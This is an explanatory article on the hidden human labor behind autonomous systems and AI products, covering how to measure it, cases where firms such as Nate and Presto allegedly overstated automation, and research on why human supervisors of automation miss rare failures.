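# The Human Labor Behind Autonomous AI Systems and What It Means for Oversight

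## The people behind autonomous systems and how to count them

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. The term covers delivery robots, driverless taxis, military drones, filters that remove social media posts, and software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Almost all of these systems depend on people, who prepare the data the system learns from, answer its requests for help while it runs, check its output, and repair it when it breaks. Some of this work gives a person control over the system, but much of it does not, and a company can employ hundreds of people to support a system without giving any of them a way to stop it.

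Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery platform, provides an everyday example. Woowa Brothers, the company behind it, put four delivery robots into commercial service in February 2025 around a store in Seoul's Gangnam district. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reported that the fleet had grown to more than 20 robots, which ran 14 hours a day and covered 99.2 percent of their travel distance without human intervention. One remote operator could oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. All of this relies on the company's own account. Lim (2026), in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, also attributes the 99.2 percent figure to Woowa Brothers.

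These reports mention only the remote operator, but the service needs other workers too. People load orders into the robot, charge it, clean it and fetch it when it breaks down. Engineers revise its software and maintain the system that updates its maps. If they trained its vision in the usual way, other people first labeled many pictures of streets. Lee does not say how many people do any of these other jobs.

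### Kinds of labor

Build-time labor is the work of collecting data, labeling it, and writing or grading examples for training and testing before a system goes into service. People paid to do this work are annotators. Runtime labor is the work of answering the system's requests, approving its outputs or taking over from it while it operates. Other people review finished work from logs, recordings or samples, after the decisions have taken effect. Machines with bodies also need people to maintain them.

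What a person can change depends on when they work on the system. An annotator who outlines pedestrians more carefully influences every later street crossing but cannot stop any of them. A remote operator may be able to stop one robot but cannot change how the fleet perceives a curb. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) accordingly distinguishes oversight at design time, run time and inspection time.

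*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) offers a finer division, based on micro-work, the small online tasks that platforms hand out to large numbers of interchangeable workers. It draws on research in France in 2017 and 2018 that used an inventory of platforms, 908 questionnaires from workers on one of them, and interviews. The paper divides the work done for AI into preparation, verification and impersonation. In preparation, workers generate or label data, for example by reading sentences aloud to train voice assistants or circling the tomatoes in photographs of salads. One worker gathered that the salads were for a nutrition app, while another did not know why the tomatoes were needed. In verification, workers check the output of a system already on the market. One interviewee spent six months listening to clips of people talking to a virtual assistant,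 most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, and correcting its transcriptions. In impersonation, a person does the job that the software is supposed to do, either entirely or at the points where it fails.

Preparation is build-time labor, impersonation is runtime labor, and verification can be either. Tubaro and her co-authors acknowledge that their categories overlap. A worker who corrects an error in real time, for example, fixes the current output and also produces training data for the next version. Anyone who assigns each hour of work to a single category has to settle such cases by convention. The researchers' evidence is qualitative, so it shows that all three kinds of work exist but not how much of each there is.

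The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave this labor its best-known name, ghost work. The term means paid work that the users of an app or website do not see and often attribute to software. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, applies it to Americans who train, test and maintain AI models.

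People disagree about whether such labor is temporary. Tubaro and her co-authors argue that it is permanent, because each technical advance changes the tasks without ending them. For example, once software could tell a dog from another animal, clients began to pay for pixel-accurate outlines. Casilli still held this view when Arets interviewed him about his later book for *The myth of automation*. The Seoul robots now need only about one-eighth as many remote interventions per delivery as they did initially. This is compatible with the claim that the labor is permanent, because total labor can rise even as labor per task falls, provided the number of tasks grows faster.

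### Three positions for a human supervisor

People who work with a running system can have different roles. Some must approve each action before it takes effect. At Julie Desk, a French company that sold an email assistant for scheduling meetings, operators approved every reply before a client received it. Other people watch the system act and may step in. A third group does something else, or waits, until the system sends a request.

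The effect of doing nothing depends on the person's position. If the operator must approve actions, inattention stops the work, which is safe, but the human workload grows in step with the output. An inattentive operator who only watches lets everything through. Watching requires noticing rare faults in a stream of correct behavior, which people do badly, for reasons that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out in 1983. A person who responds to requests avoids this tedium but receives only the problems that the software detects, so a robot that mistakes a flooded pavement for a dry one sends no request.

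According to Lee, Woowa Brothers attributes the Seoul service's gains to a monitoring system that assigns operators specific tasks when a robot needs intervention. Operators previously had to watch every robot continuously. The rise from two or three robots per operator to more than 20 therefore reflects both better driving by the robots and the fact that operators no longer look for trouble the robots have missed. Lee does not report whether anyone or anything took over that task.

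Each of these positions can amount to oversight, and each can fall short of it. Oversight means watching a system with enough knowledge, time and authority to notice a fault and change what happens. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the most careful account of what this takes. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have in order to reduce it. Their answer has four parts:

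- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it;
- self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention;
- fitting intentions, or wanting to do the job properly.

Causal power corresponds to authority, and epistemic access corresponds to knowledge. Time is not a separate condition because a shortage of it undermines the others. Someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and someone whose override button works only for an instant may not reach it. A person who can only observe fails the test, as does a person whose stop button does not work. In the paper's example, the supervisor of a fleet of autonomous vehicles also fails because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

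This argument is conceptual, and its experimental support is thinner. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash when they had been given no meaningful choice. This suggests that authority and knowledge are connected in the overseer's mind. But the finding concerns how people felt afterwards, so it is little evidence of how many crashes a better-placed overseer would prevent.

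By this standard, much runtime labor is not oversight. An operator who tells a robot which side of a construction barrier to pass is keeping the service running. She oversees the robot only if she can also see enough of the street to tell when it is behaving dangerously, and can stop it. Adding staff who only answer questions does not close the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight a system needs and the oversight it gets.

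### Autonomy as a property of people and machines together

It is odd to call autonomy a feature of the machine when people do part of the work. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, makes this point about military robots and drones. It defines autonomy as a capability that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, "within programmed boundaries," self-governing. It also says that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and that designers should think in terms of human-system collaboration rather than treat autonomy as an intrinsic property of a vehicle.

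The board therefore recommended abandoning the "levels of autonomy" on which many Pentagon-funded studies had ranked machines. A single vehicle performs many functions at once, some of which need a person while others do not, and this division changes between phases of a mission. For example, a drone that navigates by itself while an analyst examines its video operates at two levels at once.

The claim that people supervise everything should be treated with some caution. The board wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy and thought that images of uncontrolled machines were holding them back, so the statement was partly a reassurance. "At some level" is also loose enough to include a distant commander who sees almost nothing. The board's remarks on staffing are more credible. It found that designers had often divided tasks between computer and operator implicitly, without examining the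 consequences for manpower, and that forces in the field had needed additional staff to work around the limits of systems rushed into war. The task force found this without setting out to look for hidden labor. According to slides by its co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, it was instructed to assess autonomy with a focus on cutting costs and the number of personnel deployed forward.

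### Five measures

Five numbers together give a fair picture of the labor in a system. Companies rarely publish all five, and the Seoul robots are a typical case.

| Measure | What it counts | Seoul robots, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Everyone who works on the system, across all shifts | Not given |
| People on duty | Those at work at a given moment | One operator can oversee more than 20 robots |
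| Interventions per unit of output (the intervention rate) | How often a person steps in, per mile, hour, item or task | About one-eighth of the initial rate per delivery; the rate itself not given |
| Share of decisions touched | The proportion of decisions that a person sees, approves or changes | Not given; 99.2 percent of distance is free of intervention |
| Seconds per decision | The human attention that each decision receives | Not given |

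Companies like to quote their total staff when critics accuse them of neglect. This number overstates the attention a system gets, because most of the staff are off shift at any moment and many may do work unrelated to supervision. It can also understate that attention if contractors do the work and the company counts only employees.

Counting the people on duty has the opposite weakness of understating how many employees a service needs. It counts staffed posts, which are positions that somebody must occupy at a given moment. A post staffed around the clock needs cover for 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week. If employees work 40-hour weeks, that takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people, before any allowance for leave and training. If leave, sickness and training take eight weeks of each person's year, the post needs 8,736 hours of cover a year and each person works 1,760, so it takes almost five people. The Seoul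 robots run 14 hours a day. If they run every day, a single operator's post needs cover for 98 hours a week, or 98 ÷ 40 = 2.45 employees.

Intervention rates fall when a system improves, but also when a company raises the threshold at which the software calls for help, and an outsider cannot tell which happened from the rate alone. Total interventions can also rise while the rate falls, if deliveries grow fast enough. The robots' autonomous distance rose from 56 kilometers a month at launch to more than 7,000, about 125 times as far. If deliveries grew in proportion, allowing for trips that are now 17 percent longer, operators handle perhaps thirteen times as many interventions as at launch, even though each delivery needs only an eighth as many. The estimate is crude because 56 kilometers is a tiny base and excludes any distance the robots covered with help at the time.

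The choice of unit matters as much as the rate. Lee's headline is about journeys, but the 99.2 percent refers to distance. A robot that needed help for 20 meters of every 2.5-kilometer trip would cover 99.2 percent of its distance alone, yet need a person on every trip. A robot that waits five minutes at a curb for an operator adds nothing to the assisted distance while it waits.

At Julie Desk, the intervention rate was far lower than the share of decisions people touched. Tubaro and colleagues quote one of the company's founders, who said the machine did 80 percent of the work correctly and people corrected the other 20 percent. But an operator also approved every reply, so people touched 100 percent of the output. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only the 20 percent figure would picture a far smaller workforce. The 100 percent figure can also mislead, because an operator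 may only glance at a reply before approving it.

Seconds per decision can be used to tell when reviewers are only glancing at cases, but companies seldom disclose it. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, twelve people with expertise in the subject had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline cases. An average doesn't distinguish between these strategies, because in 20 minutes a person could spend 15 seconds on nearly every answer, or a full minute on 20 answers and no time on the other 62.

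A simple formula connects the measures. If a system makes *N* decisions an hour and people work on a share *p* of them for *t* seconds each, the work occupies *N* × *p* × *t* ÷ 3,600 people without a pause. Suppose a service makes 10,000 decisions an hour and sends 5 percent of them to a person for 30 seconds each. Its owner could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent automatic, but the work would occupy 4.2 people, so the service would need at least five on duty at a time and 21 employees to run around the clock.

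### Where a count should stop

The labor behind a machine has no natural boundary. Kim Byung-oh, who heads Woowa Brothers' robotics laboratory, told 전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, a Korean-language interview, that customers have to come down to the ground floor to collect their orders. Nearly 60 percent do so within a minute, but the trip deters some people from using the service. Customers who make the trip do the last part of the delivery, which a human courier would otherwise do, and this unpaid work doesn't appear in any staffing figure. Kim also said that the robots should not create new work for shop owners, and that the company was still testing this before extending the service to restaurant food.

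Whose work to count depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether robots save labor should include everything the robots need that couriers did not, such as remote operators, repairs, engineering, data labeling, and arguably the customer's minute. Packing the order can be left out because both methods require it. Someone who wants to know whether people can control the robots should count a much smaller group, those who can notice a fault and act on it. That group excludes a mechanic who replaces wheels but includes an engineer with the power to suspend the whole fleet, at least while the engineer is using that power. Sterz and colleagues similarly say that engineering decisions are not themselves part of oversight, even if the person responsible for oversight also makes them.

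Data labeling is hard to count per robot because much of it happens once. The labor per robot depends on how many robots eventually use the labeled data and how long they use it before the engineers need new data. Average labor, the total divided by the number of robots, therefore differs from marginal labor, the amount that one more robot adds. Fifty engineers and annotators average two and a half people per robot across 20 robots, but one-fortieth of a person per robot across 2,000. A falling average may therefore reflect only a larger fleet, with no robot having become more capable.

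Repair work grows roughly in proportion to the number of machines, but the number of remote operators rises in steps. A company can add robots without adding operators until those on duty have no time to spare, and then it has to staff another post. That limit depends on fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise before some of them wait for attention. Kim expects the business to become profitable at 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. At 20 robots per operator, a fleet of that size would need 100 to 150 operators on duty, and about 245 to 370 on the payroll if the 14-hour day stayed the same. This projection uses the ratio from one established service area, where the robots' daily trips keep the maps up to date. Robots in a new district that the company has not yet mapped could well need more help than the present average.

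## Products sold as AI and run by people

Woowa Brothers tells the public that there are people behind its delivery robots, though it publishes few figures about them. Other companies have told customers or investors that software was doing a job when people were doing most or all of it. According to Scientific American, Bloomberg reported in 2016 that human trainers reviewed almost every email sent to the AI assistant of a start-up called X.ai (no relation to Elon Musk's later company). Such accusations have since become common, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

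### Nate

Nate was a New York start-up with a shopping app. A user who found a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website could tap once, and the app would choose the size, fill in the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also sued him.

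According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed virtually all the orders by hand in early 2020. That February, an investor asked Saniger about the failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved." He replied that the success rate was 93 to 97 percent for "the automation piece only" and above 99 percent on the sites most important to Nate's customers. At 93 to 97 percent, people would have handled 3 to 7 of every 100 purchases, so the actual amount of human work was 14 to 33 times what that range implied. In June 2021, as Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero."

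The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the workforce consisted of hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, calling the data a trade secret. The SEC also alleges that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. Investors who tried the app would therefore have been testing a staff prepared for their orders.

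In the fall of 2021, Nate's engineers built bots, simpler programs that could buy only from websites the engineers had trained them on. The news site The Information questioned the company's use of AI in June 2022, and Nate closed in January 2023. All of this remains alleged, and Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a client alert from a law firm that defends companies against the SEC, describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to proceed toward trial instead of settling. As of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had set a status conference for November 5.

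### Presto Voice

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), software turned the customer's speech into text, a remote human agent, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and software read a confirmation back to the customer. The first version of Presto's own technology, in service from September 2022, needed an agent for every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, needed one for about 70 percent of orders.

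Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order entered entirely by an agent in the Philippines qualified as "non-intervention" if nobody in the restaurant touched it. In January 2023, one executive objected internally that Presto was quoting 95 percent to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work."

Presto corrected itself in stages after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that it used human agents. In November it said that they intervened in over 70 percent of orders, the figure repeated in Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*. It did not explain until December that this figure applied to the few restaurants in the pilot, and that agents worked on 100 percent of orders at most of the others. Even by Presto's own narrow definition, the average non-intervention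 rate was then 85 percent.

In January 2025, the SEC issued a cease-and-desist order against Presto but imposed no fine, after considering the company's finances and cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had already sold its assets to a venture capital group. Mira (2025) reported in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* that the business would keep its team, customers and voice product under a new name.

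### Just Walk Out

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take goods and leave, and Amazon uses cameras and sensors to calculate the bill. The Information reported, in a passage quoted by Retail Insight Network, that in mid-May 2022 the system required about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50. It also reported a team of more than 1,000 people, mostly in India. Amazon confirmed that it used human reviewers but declined to say how many, according to a news article reposted by Ohio State University.

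The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. Shibu wrote that about 700 of every 1,000 sales had to go through human review. That is a different claim, because 700 reviews could cover far fewer than 700 sales if reviewers looked at some sales several times. In another version, staff watched shoppers in the store live from India. According to *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, Amazon called such reports "erroneous." Its denial of live watching does not show how many sales human reviewers checked afterwards.

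In an interview for *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, said that staff label video to train the algorithms, check a small sample of visits for accuracy, and verify purchases the software identifies with low confidence. Labeling is build-time labor, although it continues after a shop opens, while verifying a doubtful purchase before the customer gets a receipt is runtime labor. Kumar acknowledged that Amazon had tagged "a significant portion" of early transactions in its large stores, but said it did not do so while generating receipts. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high, and would say only that people now review a small portion of receipts.

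Both accounts could be largely true, since staff could have annotated most sales in 2022 for training while checking few receipts. But if the reported target is genuine, Amazon considered the amount of review far too high. In April 2024 the company announced it was removing the system from 30 of its US grocery stores, while continuing to sell it to stadiums, airports and other businesses with small shops. Kumar attributed the removal to people on large grocery trips wanting a running total and other information as they shop, while Retail Insight Network blames the cost of labeling.

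### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company, built apps for clients and marketed an AI assistant called Natasha. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that human engineers did most of the coding, according to DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*. When the company became insolvent in 2025, a more dramatic story spread that 700 engineers in India had posed as the AI.

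The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* retracts that story, which the newsletter had repeated a week earlier. The Financial Times had traced it to a social media post by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no history of reporting. Former employees told the newsletter that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator on top of GPT and Claude, two commercial language models. Separately, 500 to 1,000 developers employed by outsourcing firms in several countries built apps for clients. Builder.ai openly advertised this service in its 2021 marketing, in which Natasha promised that "my network of geeks" would help build the customer's app.

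The former employees had reputations to protect, but the newsletter also makes a technical argument that does not depend on their word. A hidden programmer might have needed 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request, and by 2024 a language model could write the code much faster, so the supposed deception would have been pointless. This argument is persuasive for the 2024 code generator, but it does not apply to the 2019 report, which covered a period before such models were available.

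The allegations that ruined Builder.ai were financial. The company cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. US investigators subpoenaed its former finance chief for communications with its auditor (Bloomberg Government, *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications*, 2025). *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* (Coyle and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, faces allegations in India that he received laundered funds. Laffaz's *India's ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* links those allegations to a separate case involving Videocon and notes that no charges had been reported from the US investigation.

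### Humanoid robots on stage

Makers of humanoid robots can hide human labor by keeping the operator out of sight. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, draws on a year of research inside a robotics laboratory and on visits to technology conferences. At one conference, a speaker asked his robot for a hug and it hugged him. An operator out of the audience's view was directing its every movement with a virtual-reality headset and a remote control. This is teleoperation, in which a person directly controls a machine's movements from a distance.

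At a robot race, four engineers accompanied one humanoid around an obstacle course. Two supported a frame that would catch the robot if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control. The camera operator kept all four out of the shot. Afterwards the project lead told the crowd that this was the team's newest robot and that it was being used for the first time. That may well have been true, but it left the audience to assume the robot had run the course by itself. The essay is good evidence that such staging happens, but because it names neither the makers nor the robots, it is little help in judging how often.

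### How companies keep the labor out of sight

The four companies have left a patchy record of their labor.

| Product | People | How often people did or checked the work |
|---|---|---|
| Nate | Hundreds of contractors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office | Nearly every order until fall 2021, according to the SEC |
| Presto Voice, own technology | Not given | Every order in the first version; about 70 percent in the 2023 pilot |
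| Just Walk Out | More than 1,000, according to The Information | About 700 reviews per 1,000 sales in May 2022, which Amazon disputes |
| Builder.ai | 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers, according to The Pragmatic Engineer | Not given |

Neither the companies nor their critics report how many people are on duty at once or how many seconds they spend on each decision. The closest figure is Saniger's alleged statement that an order took 10 seconds on average. The SEC says this was false because manual entry took substantially longer.

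The concealment often starts with the product's name. "Just Walk Out" describes what the customer does but not that a person may check the receipt later. Builder.ai used the name "Natasha" for a chatbot, a code generator and several other tools, which made it hard to tell the software's work from the developers'. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial service under the Presto Voice name ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, and Presto passed on Hi Auto's performance figures without verifying them.

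Distance also helps hide the workers. A drive-through customer cannot see an agent in the Philippines, and a client's headcount does not include developers employed by an outsourcing firm. At Nate, Saniger allegedly kept the facts from staff as well by telling the automation engineers not to report their progress to other employees, much as a confidentiality agreement would.

Narrow definitions are harder to detect because the resulting number can be correct. Presto's "non-intervention" rate excluded interventions by people outside the restaurant, and Saniger's success rate excluded failures outside "the automation piece." If no definition would produce a flattering number, a company can withhold the number. Nate's trade-secret claim, Amazon's refusal to give its review rate, and robotaxi companies' silence about how often people step in all have this effect.

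### Fraud, temporary backup and disclosed service

These cases differ in how much the companies disclosed and what they intended. If the allegations against Saniger are true, he committed fraud by giving investors an automation rate he knew was false. The SEC found that Presto's statements were materially misleading, but the main provision it applied, Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, requires only negligence. Amazon describes its reviewers as trainers of the software and a backup for uncertain cases, but how much work they did is still disputed. Builder.ai advertised the human service its outsourced developers provided, and any misconduct in its accounts would be a separate matter.

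Prosecutors have had little trouble applying existing law to AI. Quinn Emanuel compares these cases to Theranos, the blood-testing company that ran most samples on modified commercial machines while promoting its own analyzer. Some prosecutions of AI companies concern matters other than automation. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes an indictment of two former iLearningEngines executives over statements about the company's financial condition.

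Companies often defend hidden labor by saying that people do the work at first to teach the software to do it later. This does happen. The Seoul delivery robots, for example, now need far less help per delivery than at launch. If the defense held for these products, the share of work done by people should have fallen.

At Presto, the share of orders that needed human help fell from 100 percent to about 70 percent in the pilot restaurants, but did not fall at most of the others before December 2023. At Nate, the share of purchases completed manually fell once the bots arrived, though the SEC does not say by how much. The bots were a substitute for the AI that the manual work was supposedly leading to, and prosecutors say that this AI was never able to complete purchases consistently. Amazon needed to cut reviews by a factor of 14 to 35 to reach its reported target, and Kumar's "small portion"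 is too vague to show whether it did. There are no figures over time for Builder.ai.

Training does not always end, either. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that planned changes to store layouts and product selection would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. A shop that keeps changing would therefore keep needing annotators, much as Tubaro and her co-authors would predict.

Even when a company is right that its product will need less human labor over time, that excuses using the labor but not hiding it. The company can publish the share of work done by people each quarter and let investors judge the trend.

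### Judging a system that does not exist

Hidden labor misleads anyone assessing a product, even one that works well. In January 2022 a Presto executive wrote that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans." A restaurant chain that measured this accuracy would have been measuring the software and the human agents together, without learning how the software performed alone or what would happen on a night when too few agents came to work. If the chain didn't know about the agents, it would have had no reason to ask how many there were.

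Investors make the same mistake when they judge how easily a company can grow. Software that takes 95 percent of orders without human help can spread to new restaurants with few extra staff, but a service in which people enter every order needs more agents with each restaurant it adds. A financial analyst who followed Presto believed that its rates referred to any human involvement, and learned from the November 2023 filing that they did not.

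A regulator who thinks a product is fully automatic will examine the software and overlook the workers' training, workload and access to personal data. Nate's users, for instance, probably did not expect that call-center staff might handle their billing details. The regulator may also miss that the workers can be a useful safeguard. Kumar told Del Rey that a system "can't audit itself," and Amazon's reviewers come closest to oversight in these cases because they can correct a doubtful receipt before the customer gets it. Presto's agents were less able to catch errors because they worked from the text that the software produced. An agent who could not also hear the customer might enter a plausible but mistaken order without noticing.

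False accusations do similar damage. People who believed that Builder.ai had no AI were looking for hidden programmers when they should have been examining the company's revenue figures. Securities law protects only some of the people misled. The SEC could act against Presto because the company had sold shares on the strength of its claims. If Presto had made the same claims only to restaurants, they would not have been securities fraud. Requiring companies to publish staffing figures would take a different kind of law.

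## Why supervising automation is hard

A company could disclose every worker behind its product and still not know whether those workers would catch the product's mistakes. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, mostly with radar operators, pilots and industrial plant staff. In the best-known account, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can enlarge the problems of its human operators instead of removing them. She wrote mainly about control rooms in process industries such as chemicals and power, with some examples from aircraft.

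### Bainbridge's argument

The argument is that designers who think operators are unreliable want to eliminate them, but designers make errors too and can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of leftover tasks that nobody planned as a job.

A person supervising automation usually watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. A takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary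 operation did.

Taking over also requires knowing how the plant behaves, which operators learn by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that people would understand or remember much of this from a classroom. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who must intervene within seconds has no time for this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

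Hiring someone unskilled to watch the plant and call a supervisor when needed doesn't work, because the supervisor's skills fade too and people are poor at watching for rare events. An alarm can detect those events, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. The owner installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person can, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgment should be good enough for that if it was too weak to make the decisions.

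As one remedy, Bainbridge proposed that a process shut itself down if it can stop cheaply and safely. An aircraft in flight can't do that, and some failures happen too fast for any human to respond. For the remaining cases, operators need practice, either by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Operators get much of this practice during normal work if alarms are frequent, but in a plant that almost never fails, all of it must come from training. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

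Operators get less practice at taking over as a machine becomes more reliable. An operator who works 1,760 hours a year on a machine that needs a takeover every 10 hours gets 176 chances a year to practice. If engineers improve the machine until it needs one every 10,000 hours, the same operator takes over about once in six years. Simulators can replace only some of this practice because they can't reproduce faults that no one has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover.

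Her paper reports no experiment of its own, and its conclusion about training begins with "perhaps." But other researchers have tested most of the steps in her argument.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar observers flying over the Bay of Biscay missed more signs of German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised. A pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

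Detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low, a pattern now called the vigilance decrement. A break restored performance completely. In another version, participants waited for a telephone message while they watched. When a message came after an hour, urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Telling participants that an aircraft had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals had no effect.

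Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that nobody, however motivated, can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Mackworth's results are less extreme. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, puts the fall in accuracy at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories that used similar tasks. Observers detected roughly 67 to 85 percent of signals at the start and 50 to 75 percent at the end. In all three, the share of signals missed at the start was larger than the additional share missed by the end, so shorter shifts would fix less than half of the problem.

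People are more likely to miss an event simply because it is rare. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2 to 36 percent. When such rows were more common, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a task modeled on baggage screening. Observers missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30 percent when they appeared in one image in a hundred. As a system's errors become rarer, its supervisor may therefore miss a larger share of them, although the total number missed will usually still fall.

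Researchers disagree about why observers start to miss signals. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two possibilities. Observers may become less able to distinguish a signal from the background. This ability is called sensitivity, *d*′, and is measured as the distance between the average impressions that the signal and the background produce, divided by the spread of those impressions. Or observers may distinguish signals as well as before but need stronger evidence before they report one. Many experiments find the second change, possibly because people gradually learn how rare the signals are.

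When observers make almost no false alarms, it is hard to tell whether they have become less sensitive to signals or more cautious about reporting them. Greater caution should reduce both correct reports and false alarms, but false alarms that are already near zero can barely fall, so only the drop in correct reports shows up, and it looks like a loss of sensitivity. Some observers also stop looking for a while. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case.

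If people miss faults because they have stopped expecting them, an employer can plant test faults and tell workers how many they caught. Experiments show that people who train with frequent signals later do better even when signals are rare. Planted faults will help less when people miss faults because they have looked away. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing computer failures would make operators distrust the system, so workers would need to know that the planted faults were tests.

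The laboratory tasks are simple, and studies of harder tasks have had inconsistent results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when people monitored three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Several hundred practice trials can make detection automatic enough to prevent the decline. A remote operator watching street video may therefore do better or worse than a volunteer watching a clock, and an employer would have to measure the operator's performance to find out.

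### Complacency

Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

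After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. When the experimenters then made monitoring the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability. This second result counts against boredom as an explanation for the 1993 findings. Participants missed failures when they had other work to do, which suggests that they were moving their attention away from a task the routine seemed to be handling well.

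It is often sensible to check reliable automation less often. A person who checks three tasks equally, although one almost never needs it, will do worse on the other two. But however supervisors divide their attention, they will not be well prepared for the rare failure. Hiring experienced people does not help much either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

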